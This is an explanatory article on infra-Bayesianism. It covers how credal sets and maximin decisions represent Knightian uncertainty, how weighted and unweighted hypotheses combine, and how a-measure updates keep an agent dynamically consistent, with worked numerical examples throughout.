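# How infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty about observations with sets of probability measures

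## Beliefs as sets of probability distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe exactly. A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with one probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions, assigns them no weights, and judges each course of action by its lowest expected value under any of them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor), who research AI alignment theory, launched infra-Bayesianism in 2020 with a long series of posts that opens with their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

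Infra-Bayesianism aims to close a gap in the guarantees for Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. It then updates the weights as evidence comes in. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging of opinions, for example, guarantees that the agent's predictions eventually approach the true probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a weight above zero, a condition learning theorists call realizability. When realizability fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

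How much harm a false assumption does depends on the case, as Brittany Gelb (2025) shows in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with an agent that watches coin flips. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely, so after h heads in n flips it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the assumption is false, but the forecast settles at 1/2, which is as good as any fixed bias could do. Suppose instead that the runs double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives the next head a probability of 6/9, or 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. After the following run of sixteen heads, the forecast is 22/33, again 2/3, and the next thirty-two flips are all tails.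 The errors continue however much data the agent sees, and each period of error lasts longer than the one before.

A programmer could add the doubling pattern to the class, but the deeper worry is that no class an agent can use is rich enough. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kosoy argued that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent is, and the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The class therefore excludes any world that contains the agent or rivals of the same size. There is also a logical version of the problem, since an agent that is told what it is about to do may do the opposite. Gelb calls this limitation irreflexivity.

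It is less clear that irreflexivity alone blocks learning. A reader of Gelb's post pointed out that an agent can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never compute. Suppose a black box labels every network either with the size of its largest group of mutually linked nodes or with the size of its largest group of nodes that have no links among them. Both numbers are infeasible to compute in general, but one query is enough to identify the rule, because a fully connected network of n > 1 nodes is labelled n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replying in the same thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it implausible that a class people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn would also contain an exact description of the real universe. This is a stronger argument for non-realizability, though it rests on a judgement about how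 complicated the world is, which few people would dispute, rather than on a theorem about self-reference.

### Agents and histories

The coin-watcher only predicts. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, the second post in Gelb's series, introduces the standard vocabulary for an agent that also acts. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. For example, an agent might bet on the weather for two days. Each morning its action is to bet on rain or dry weather, and by evening it observes which it was.

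A history is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "bet dry, rain, bet rain, rain". An infinite history, treated as already fixed, is also called a destiny. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every finite history. One policy here is to bet on dry the first day and, on the second, on whatever weather the first day brought. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. In this example, rain has probability 0.3 on the first day, and on the second day 0.6 after rain and 0.3 after a dry day. The bets don't affect the weather here, but in general an environment may depend on the agent's actions. A utility function gives each history a number, here the share of bets won.

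A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. The probability of each history is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Rain then rain has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the agent wins one bet. The agent wins no bets in rain then dry, which has probability 0.12, one in dry then rain, which has probability 0.21, and both in dry then dry, which has probability 0.49. The expected utility is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.685, and none of the other seven deterministic policies does better.

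### Knightian uncertainty and credal sets

In that calculation, every probability was given. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty over possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities. It differs from assigning probabilities with little confidence, because an agent that does so still has probabilities.

A set of distributions lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and an agent suspects that every second bit is 0 but has no idea about the rest. Kosoy and Appel represent this suspicion as the set of all distributions under which every second bit is certainly 0. The hypothesis can still be true whatever rule the other bits follow, even one that no computer could produce. Filan asked why the agent shouldn't just average over the set with a prior, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy answered that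 the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits the agent knows nothing about. Since the agent can only handle distributions of limited complexity, it would again be assuming, with certainty, that the whole world is simple.

Infra-Bayesianism represents each belief as a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own boundary. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval. For example, an agent might believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 if it rains then has an expected value between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent values it at the minimum, 0.3. A bet that pays 1 if it stays dry has an expected value between 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent values it at 0.4.

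The two values add up to 0.7, but both bets held together are worth exactly 1, because their combined payoff is certain to be 1. The separate values add up to less because each bet has a different worst-case distribution. The rain bet does worst when the chance of rain is 0.3, and the dry bet does worst when it is 0.6. The same interval makes the agent trade cautiously. It will buy the rain bet for less than 0.3, sell it for more than 0.6, and do neither at prices in between.

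Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the general rule as follows, where K is the credal set, ν one of its members, b the unknown state of the world and r(a, b) the reward for decision a in that state:

a* = argmax over a of [ min over ν in K of E_ν[ r(a, b) ] ]

The agent finds the lowest expected reward of each decision over the set, then takes the decision for which this number is highest. This rule is called maximin. Under maximin, requiring the set to be convex doesn't change the value of any decision. The expected value under a mixture of two distributions lies between its values under the two, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the minimum. An agent that thought the chance of rain was either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.6 would value every bet the same as the agent with the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.6.

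The maximin rule judges an action by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, not by its worst possible outcome. The worst outcome of the rain bet is a payoff of 0, so an agent guided by worst outcomes would swap the bet for a certain 0.1. The maximin agent keeps the bet because its lowest expected payoff is 0.3. The agent computes expected utility as usual under each distribution and is pessimistic only about which distribution to use. If the set has just one member, the rule reduces to Bayesian expected utility.

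An agent that acts over time chooses a whole policy. In the two-day betting example, let the chance of rain on each day be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, whatever happened before. The policy that was best in the single environment, which bets on the second day that the first day's weather will repeat, now guarantees an expected utility of only 0.37. Betting on dry both days guarantees 0.4, the most that any of the eight policies can. The agent therefore forgoes a pattern it might have exploited, because the pattern may not exist.

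Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member of the set. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is that of a zero-sum game, but that this opponent is only a device for representing aversion to the Knightian part of the uncertainty. As in such a game, and unlike in Bayesian theory, randomising can help. If the agent is offered either the rain bet or the dry bet for free, its worst-case expected value is 0.3 for the rain bet and 0.4 for the dry bet. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the chance of rain, which is worth 0.5. This assumes that the coin is outside the uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel prefer not to assume this, so they work with deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or others may read it.

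Gelb gives an example in which a set of distributions protects an agent in a way that no single distribution could. Two yes-or-no questions have four equally likely combinations of answers. Omega, a very good predictor of both the answers and its opponents, asks one of the two questions. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline; a correct bet gains 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian, has a joint distribution over the answers and which question Omega will ask, and he assumes that his bet does not affect the answers. Whatever his distribution, once he hears the question he gives yes or no a probability of at least 1/2 and expects to gain at least 0.05 by betting on it, so he always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can ask one he gets wrong the other three quarters of the time, and his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75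 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid's belief is the set of all such joint distributions. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks the question against her, so betting is worth −0.475 and declining is worth 0. She therefore declines, which protects her against an adversarial Omega. But she would also decline if Omega chose its questions by coin flip and the bets were as good as they look. Whether agents in general should accept this tradeoff is disputed.

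### Ellsberg's urns

People sometimes behave like Ingrid. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Most people he asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to bet on the urn with the known proportion, whichever colour they were betting on.

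No prior fits these preferences. Preferring the known urn for red means giving red in the unknown urn a probability below 1/2, and preferring it for black means giving black a probability below 1/2, but the two probabilities must sum to 1. Kosoy represents the preferences with a credal set in which the probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t. Either bet on that urn is then worth 100 × (1/2 − t) dollars, or $40 if t is 0.1, compared with $50 for either bet on the known urn.

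Ellsberg's second version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so these preferences violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Someone who considers any number of black balls from 15 to 45 possible, and judges each bet by its worst expectation, has the same preferences. With a $100 prize, they value red at about $33, black at $17, "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $50.

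Ellsberg also saw that his subjects were not choosing by worst outcomes. All the bets have the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best outcome, so such a rule would have left people indifferent. Several economists, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to Savage's axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, thought through the conflict between their choices and the axioms and stood by their choices, so they were not just confused.

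Ellsberg's urns show that people's orderly, considered behaviour can be impossible to describe with one distribution but simple to describe with several. They do not single out maximin as the rule people follow. The abstract of Ellsberg's paper describes a milder pattern, in which people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. This can be modelled as maximin over a set of distributions shrunk towards the best estimate.

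### Where the theory comes from

Most of this is older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who published *On Indeterminate Probabilities* in 1974, named credal sets. He thought an imprecise belief need not be muddled. In a later passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he attributes the refusal to name a number to "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a general theory on lower previsions, his term for the highest prices at which a person would buy each gamble, such as the 0.3 for the rain bet.

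Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the decision rule its classic foundation in economics in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Starting from preferences instead of beliefs, they proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. The novelty is in two of the axioms. The first weakens the usual independence axiom. Mixing two options with the same sure thing must not reverse the preference between them, but mixing them with another gamble may, because a gamble can be a hedge. The second, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. The coin toss between the rain bet and the dry bet was a hedge of this kind.

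Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem concerns a single choice. Kosoy and Appel address a question it leaves open, which is how an agent should learn over a long run of actions and observations. Kosoy told Filan that she was only vaguely acquainted with imprecise probability when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a way to revise its set of distributions without overturning its earlier plans. Credal sets alone hold too little information for this, so Kosoy and Appel extended them with what they call a-measures, which also record value already guaranteed elsewhere. They also wanted a learning guarantee that, if the real world lies inside one of the agent's sets, the agent will in time do at least as well as the worst case of that set allows.

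They also wanted to handle problems in which the environment depends on the agent's policy because the environment contains something that predicts what the agent would do. In the interview, Kosoy called this a special case of non-realizability. An agent that others can predict perfectly cannot also predict them, so none of the hypotheses it can describe in full will match its environment.

Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend the 2020 posts as an introduction, as they warn at the top of the first one, because the notation is obsolete and the presentation was not designed for teaching. They instead recommend that newcomers read Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which she began to publish in 2025, though the 2020 posts contain some results that appear nowhere else. Gelb uses losses instead of utilities, so her version of the rule is minimax, which minimizes the worst-case expected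 loss.

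## Combining probabilities with unweighted possibilities

A credal set is a single hypothesis, and an agent that has to learn about its world needs many hypotheses. For a string of bits, one hypothesis might restrict only the even-numbered bits, another only the odd-numbered bits, and another how each bit relates to the next. Kosoy told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent puts a prior over these sets, just as a Bayesian agent puts a prior over single distributions.

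An agent can also leave whole hypotheses unweighted, as it does the probability measures within each set. How cautious the agent is depends heavily on which uncertainties it leaves unweighted.

### Mixtures and unions

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about the bits. Under the partial hypothesis, every even-numbered bit comes from a fresh flip of a fair coin, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Under the full hypothesis, every bit comes from a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6. The partial hypothesis is a large credal set P, and the full hypothesis is a set F with one member.

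A weighted mixture combines the two with a prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which uses this operation. If P has weight w, the mixture is

{ w·μ + (1 − w)·ν : μ in P, ν in F }

Each member of the mixture comes from picking one member of each set and averaging the two by weight. The picks are independent, so the average is lowest when each pick is the worst in its own set. The worst-case expectation of any payoff f is therefore the weighted sum of the two separate worst-case expectations:

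E_mixture[f] = w·E_P[f] + (1 − w)·E_F[f]

An unweighted union, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture, simply pools the members of both sets. Its worst case is the worse of the two worst cases:

E_union[f] = min( E_P[f], E_F[f] )

The pooled set may not be convex, but adding the missing averages changes no value, as before. For bets that pay 1, and with a weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis, the values are:

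| Bet | Partial | Full | Mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 is 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bit 1 is 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bit 2 is 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Bit 2 is 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

An agent with the mixture would pay 0.2 for a bet that bit 1 is 1, but an agent with the union would not. Adding a hypothesis to a union can never raise the value of a bet, so including the full hypothesis does not help the union agent on bit 1.

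The two operations can be nested in any order, and the order affects the result. The partial hypothesis already contains both, because it assigns probabilities to the coin but not to the odd bits. In a bet that bits 1 and 2 are equal, bit 1 is set before the flip, so the agent averages over the flip for each value of bit 1. Each average is 1/2, so the worst case is also 1/2. In a bet that bits 2 and 3 are equal, bit 3 comes after the flip and may depend on it, so the worst case for each result of the flip is that bit 3 differs. The bet then pays 0 for either result, and the average is 0.

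Adding a prior creates three layers, with probabilities assigned to sets of probability distributions. One reader asked Kosoy how an agent could justify a probability for a hypothesis when the truth lies outside everything it can describe. She replied that the agent's hypotheses probably include a coarser description that is true. For example, one could start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that are too complex to use, replace each description with a simpler set that contains it, and keep the weights. This explains what the weights could mean, but an agent could not carry out the procedure because it cannot work with the original prior. Kosoy also allows the prior itself to be a set, for an agent that cannot settle on weights.

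### Constant and changing unknowns

The order of nesting also determines whether an agent can learn from experience. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent assigns no probabilities to these two biases. It guesses every flip and scores 1 for each correct guess. If the coin keeps the same bias throughout, the agent faces a union of two whole sequences of flips. If the bias may change before every flip, for any reason, the agent faces a new union at each flip.

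Whether the bias is constant or changing makes no difference on the first flip, where either guess has a worst-case value of 0.2, but it makes a large difference over many flips. With a constant bias, an agent that always guesses the side that has come up more often will be right about 80% of the time in the long run, whichever bias the coin has. With a changing bias, for any policy, the credal set contains a distribution in which every flip favours the side the agent does not guess, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.2 per flip, and the record of past flips does not help. Appel used a contrast like this to explain why only some hypotheses are learnable.

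Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a choice between two levers, each of which paid 1 with a probability that an unknown mechanism chose anew at every step. The probability ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for lever 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for lever 2. The agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if lever 1 repeatedly paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because a hostile mechanism could make lever 1 pay well and then lower its payoff once the agent switched.

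The infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. According to the paper, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull lever 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an infra-Bayesian agent can act on the ranges without choosing a prior than that it outperforms sensible Bayesians.

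### Disasters

Several readers of the 2020 posts worried that worst-case reasoning would make an agent obsess over disasters. One pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he does not choose policies by how they perform in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent does not consider the worst case overall, because it has a prior over many hypotheses. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of such a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. In her summary, the agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

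Another reader imagined an agent playing slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. Appel answered with some algebra. Let D(π) be the worst-case value of policy π under the disaster hypothesis, N(π) its value under the normal one, and w the weight of the disaster hypothesis. Then

V(π) = w·D(π) + (1 − w)·N(π)

If the agent is doomed whatever it does, D is the same for every policy and cancels when the agent compares two of them:

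V(π) − V(π′) = (1 − w)·(N(π) − N(π′))

Suppose w is 0.05 and two machines pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. If the meteor makes everything worth 0, the machines are worth 0.57 and 0.475. If a "meteor of bliss" makes everything worth 1 instead, they are worth 0.62 and 0.525. The first machine is worth 0.095 more in both cases.

This reply requires the disaster hypothesis to have a weight. In an unweighted union with the normal hypothesis, both machines would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The reply also requires that the agent's actions make no difference in the disaster, but the same reader noted that a meteor would still leave some things worth doing, such as saying tearful goodbyes. If goodbyes raise the value of the disaster from 0 to 0.01, they add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the weighted value. The agent will say them only if doing so barely reduces the value of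 the normal case. Appel's example was calling your parents. With the unweighted union, the agent would give up the slot machines to say goodbye.

A harder case is one where the agent's actions greatly change how bad the worst case can be. A reader suggested that a maximin agent might destroy resources just so that an adversary couldn't use them. Appel modelled this with a hostile hypothesis, under which the possible harm grows with the available energy, and a normal one. Acting normally is worth 0 under the hostile hypothesis and 1 under the normal one. Burning the energy is worth x under the hostile hypothesis and y under the normal one. If the hostile hypothesis has weight w, the agent acts normally when

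(1 − w)·(1 − y) ≥ w·x

If burning the energy is worth 0.2 under both hypotheses, the agent acts normally as long as w is at most 0.8. Appel added that with more options, the agent would probably act normally at first and start burning energy only if things went badly.

So the agent may destroy resources if it gives the hostile hypothesis enough weight or puts it in an unweighted union with the normal one. Part of this problem also arises without maximin. A Bayesian agent can have hypotheses under which it is doomed unless it performs some exact sequence of actions, and if all its hypotheses are like that, it will perform the sequence required by the one with the most weight. As long as all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the problem is milder than Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates a decision. With that bound, a hypothesis of weight w can change the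 difference in value between two policies by at most w.

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by not assigning a probability to a possible disaster. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also sometimes gives a reward of −1000, and in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned equal probabilities to the two arrangements of the levers but did not assign probabilities to the safe and risky worlds.

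When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret (the total reward missed compared with the best policy) of 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, but one whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the poorer lever in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it 99 times in a typical run and the Bayesian agent pulled it once. Giving the risky world a weight of 0.01 would have removed this extra regret, but also the protection against a wrong prior.

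People do not seem to reason like this agent. In the discussion *Is infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning*, one participant normally assumes that nothing has optimised the noise that an unexplained source adds to an action's results. An infra-Bayesian agent can include a hypothesis under which the noise is random, so it doesn't have to treat all noise as hostile. A harder objection in the discussion is that which utility function leads an agent to a given good policy depends on how the agent makes decisions, so the one that works for a worst-case reasoner may look strange to people.

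### Why the worst case

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the 2020 posts for a newsletter, asked why an agent should use the worst case for its unweighted uncertainty. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give all the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match. He did not think risk aversion was a sufficient reason to use the worst case, since human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

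Kosoy's main answer was that maximin provides the learning guarantee she and Appel wanted, as long as the agent's class of hypotheses is learnable. Best-case reasoning provides no comparable guarantee. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, a best-case agent values the rain bet at 0.6 and would pay 0.5 for it, although it may be worth only 0.3. Kosoy agreed with Shah that a suitably adjusted form of best-case reasoning could handle a perfect predictor equally well, so her case for maximin depends on the learning guarantee.

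She also cited a theorem, which she described as unpublished, that virtually any guarantee one might want can be put in infra-Bayesian form. The theorem concerns an agent with a list of increasingly strict demands, where demand n requires an expected utility of at least g_n(μ) in every environment μ. The agent wants to meet the strictest demand it can. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions about the functions g_n, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which maximin achieves this. Appel states a result of similar form in a separate post.

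Shah had also asked why some rules work and others don't. Kosoy pointed to a well-known alternative, minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. She said it reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. Suppose an agent can choose between the rain bet and a certain payment of 0.35. Maximin picks the certain payment, because the rain bet may be worth only 0.3. Minimax regret picks the rain bet, because its regret is at most 0.05, while the certain payment has a regret of 0.25 if the chance of rain is 0.6.

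We can add to each distribution a bonus of 1 minus the best expected value available under it. The bonus is 0.65 when the chance of rain is 0.3 and 0.4 when it is 0.6. With the bonus, the rain bet has a worst case of 0.3 + 0.65 = 0.95 and the certain payment has a worst case of 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75, so maximin now picks the rain bet too. But the bonuses depend on the payoffs, so the adjusted hypothesis no longer describes only the weather.

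Kosoy later gave a similar reduction for the Hurwicz rule, which values each action at a weighted average of its worst and best cases. With equal weights, the rain bet is worth 0.45 and the dry bet 0.55, so the rule picks the dry bet. The dry bet does best when the chance of rain is 0.3. Mixing the original interval equally with that distribution gives an interval from 0.3 to 0.45. On this new interval, the dry bet's worst case is 0.55, and maximin also picks it. Again, the new set depends on the payoffs. These reductions show that maximin can reproduce the choices of other rules, but they don't give a reason to prefer maximin.

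A different defence starts from preferences. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms on preferences imply maximin over a convex set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. The argument will convince only people who accept the axioms, including uncertainty aversion.

Shah was still unsure whether a set of distributions should describe reality or an attitude to risk. In his example, an agent knows that the even bits come from a fair coin and suspects that the odd bits, which another agent chooses, are slightly more often 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet. Kosoy replied that a credal set does make a claim about reality, namely that the true distribution is in the set. She added that if utility is linear in money, an agent with a credal set never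 needs to make a small bet, because the worst-case gain is proportional to the stake and the best stake is therefore everything or nothing.

Appel answered by giving the suspicion its own hypothesis, like the full hypothesis above. A $1 bet at even odds that an odd bit is 1 has an expected gain of $0.20 under the full hypothesis and a worst-case loss of $1 under the partial one. The agent therefore takes a single bet only if it gives the full hypothesis a weight of more than 5/6. Appel expected an agent that can bet repeatedly to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

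## Updating on an observation without abandoning earlier plans

A Bayesian agent updates by conditioning its distribution on what it observes. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) describes two problems with updating a credal set the same way, by conditioning every distribution in it and keeping the results as the new set. The agent forgets how well each distribution predicted the observation, and it may abandon the plan that was best beforehand.

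### Conditioning every distribution

The first problem arises with the earlier coin, whose constant bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. The agent watches one flip, then guesses the next and scores 1 if it is right. Its best plan is to guess whatever the first flip showed, because two flips agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 under either bias. No other deterministic plan guarantees an expected score above 0.32.

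Suppose the first flip lands heads. Under each bias the flips are independent, so conditioning on this result, or even on a thousand heads in a row, leaves the two forecasts for the next flip at 0.2 and 0.8. Either guess then has a worst-case value of 0.2, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

Kosoy and Appel give an example of the second problem, in which both hypotheses predict the observation equally well. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says. On heads, it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The four deterministic plans have these expected rewards:

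| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent, although beforehand it preferred one plan to the other by 0.25.

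A small change to the payoffs turns the agent's indifference into a strict preference for breaking its plan. A reader of the post supposed that REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1, instead of 0, for saying "heads" on heads. Beforehand, naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.3, so always saying "tails" is still best. After heads, however, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails".

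### Measures with a guaranteed value

One way to preserve information about likelihoods is to skip the last step of conditioning, which scales each distribution back up to a total of 1. Suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Restricting each to the observed event leaves measures with totals of 0.5 and 0.01, so the fifty-fold difference remains.

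On its own, this makes matters worse. The agent judges each action by its lowest value across the measures, and every action has a low value under a measure that totals 0.01. Most decisions would therefore depend on B because it gave the observation a low probability. The calculation leaves out the value expected under B from the cases that did not happen, which had a probability of 0.99.

Suppose the agent chooses between two bets after the observation. Given the observation, bet 1 has an expected value of 0.5 under A and 0.2 under B, and bet 2 has 0.2 under A and 0.5 under B. Without the observation, the agent would have received 0.6 under either distribution, which contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to its overall expected value under A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under B.

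| Bet and method | A | B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, scaled measures only | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Bet 2, scaled measures only | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Bet 1, with the other value added | 0.55 | 0.596 | 0.55 |
| Bet 2, with the other value added | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.4 |

With scaled measures alone, the agent picks bet 2, as B recommends. With the other value added, it picks bet 1, as A recommends.

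Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (m, b), which they call an a-measure, short for affine measure. Here m is a measure whose total need not be 1, and b is a number of at least 0 that records value already guaranteed elsewhere. Writing m(f) for the sum of f weighted by m, or the integral if there are infinitely many outcomes, the pair assigns a payoff f the value

m(f) + b

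The worst-case expectation of f is the lowest value of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in the set, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every m has total measure 1 and every b is 0.

The raw update changes each pair when an observation arrives. Let L be 1 on outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on the others. The agent also needs an off-event utility g, which gives the value of each outcome that the observation excluded. The update is

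(m, b) → ( m restricted to L, b + m((1 − L)·g) )

It removes the part of m outside the event and adds the value of that part to b. The same update can be written in terms of worst-case expectations, with E for the old one and E′ for the new one:

E′[f] = E[ L·f + (1 − L)·g ]

To evaluate f after the observation, the agent uses its old belief to evaluate a payoff that equals f on the event and g everywhere else. Updating each pair (m, b) and then evaluating f gives the same result, because the updated pair values f at m(L·f) + b + m((1 − L)·g), which is the value the old pair gave to the combined payoff. The lowest value over the set is therefore also the same.

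L can also take values between 0 and 1, which is useful for noisy evidence. If the observed sensor reading has probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in another, L equals those probabilities in the two states. Each state then contributes partly to the new measure and partly to b.

In Kosoy and Appel's example, the agent sees heads and knows that it would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. That answer would have paid 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of 1/2, so b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Each measure has a total of 0.5 left on heads.

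| After heads, the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", and the two worst cases are the same as those of the corresponding plans before the observation. In the reader's version, the value of saying "heads" rises to 0.3, which is still below 0.5. The agent with the biased coin also keeps its plan. After the first flip lands heads, guessing heads is worth 0.68 under either bias, while guessing tails has a worst case of 0.2.

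### Why the plan survives

Kosoy and Appel call this property dynamic consistency, and its proof is short. If two policies π and π′ differ only in what they do after some history h, an agent that has seen h ranks them as it did at the start.

Let U be the utility function, and let L be 1 on the histories that begin with h and 0 on the rest. In any environment e, the expected utility of π splits into two parts:

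E_{e,π}[U] = E_{e,π}[L·U] + E_{e,π}[(1 − L)·U]

The second part is the same for π′, because the two policies act identically unless h occurs. Call it b_e. If the agent uses its own utility function as g, and fills in its own plan for the other histories, b_e is exactly what the raw update stores for that environment. The value of continuing with π after the update is therefore

min over e of ( E_{e,π}[L·U] + b_e ) = min over e of E_{e,π}[U]

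The right-hand side is the value of π at the start. The same holds for π′, so the ranking of π and π′ cannot change. If the original belief already contained b terms, they are added to both sides.

Conditioning every environment on h breaks the argument because it drops b_e and divides the remaining part of each environment by that environment's own probability of h. Both changes can affect some environments more than others, so a different environment may become the worst case.

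### Rescaling

After a raw update, the constant payoffs 0 and 1 usually no longer have worst-case expectations of 0 and 1. Kosoy and Appel restore them by subtracting the new value of 0 and dividing by the gap between the new values of 1 and 0:

E[f | L] = ( E[L·f + (1 − L)·g] − E[(1 − L)·g] ) / ( E[L + (1 − L)·g] − E[(1 − L)·g] )

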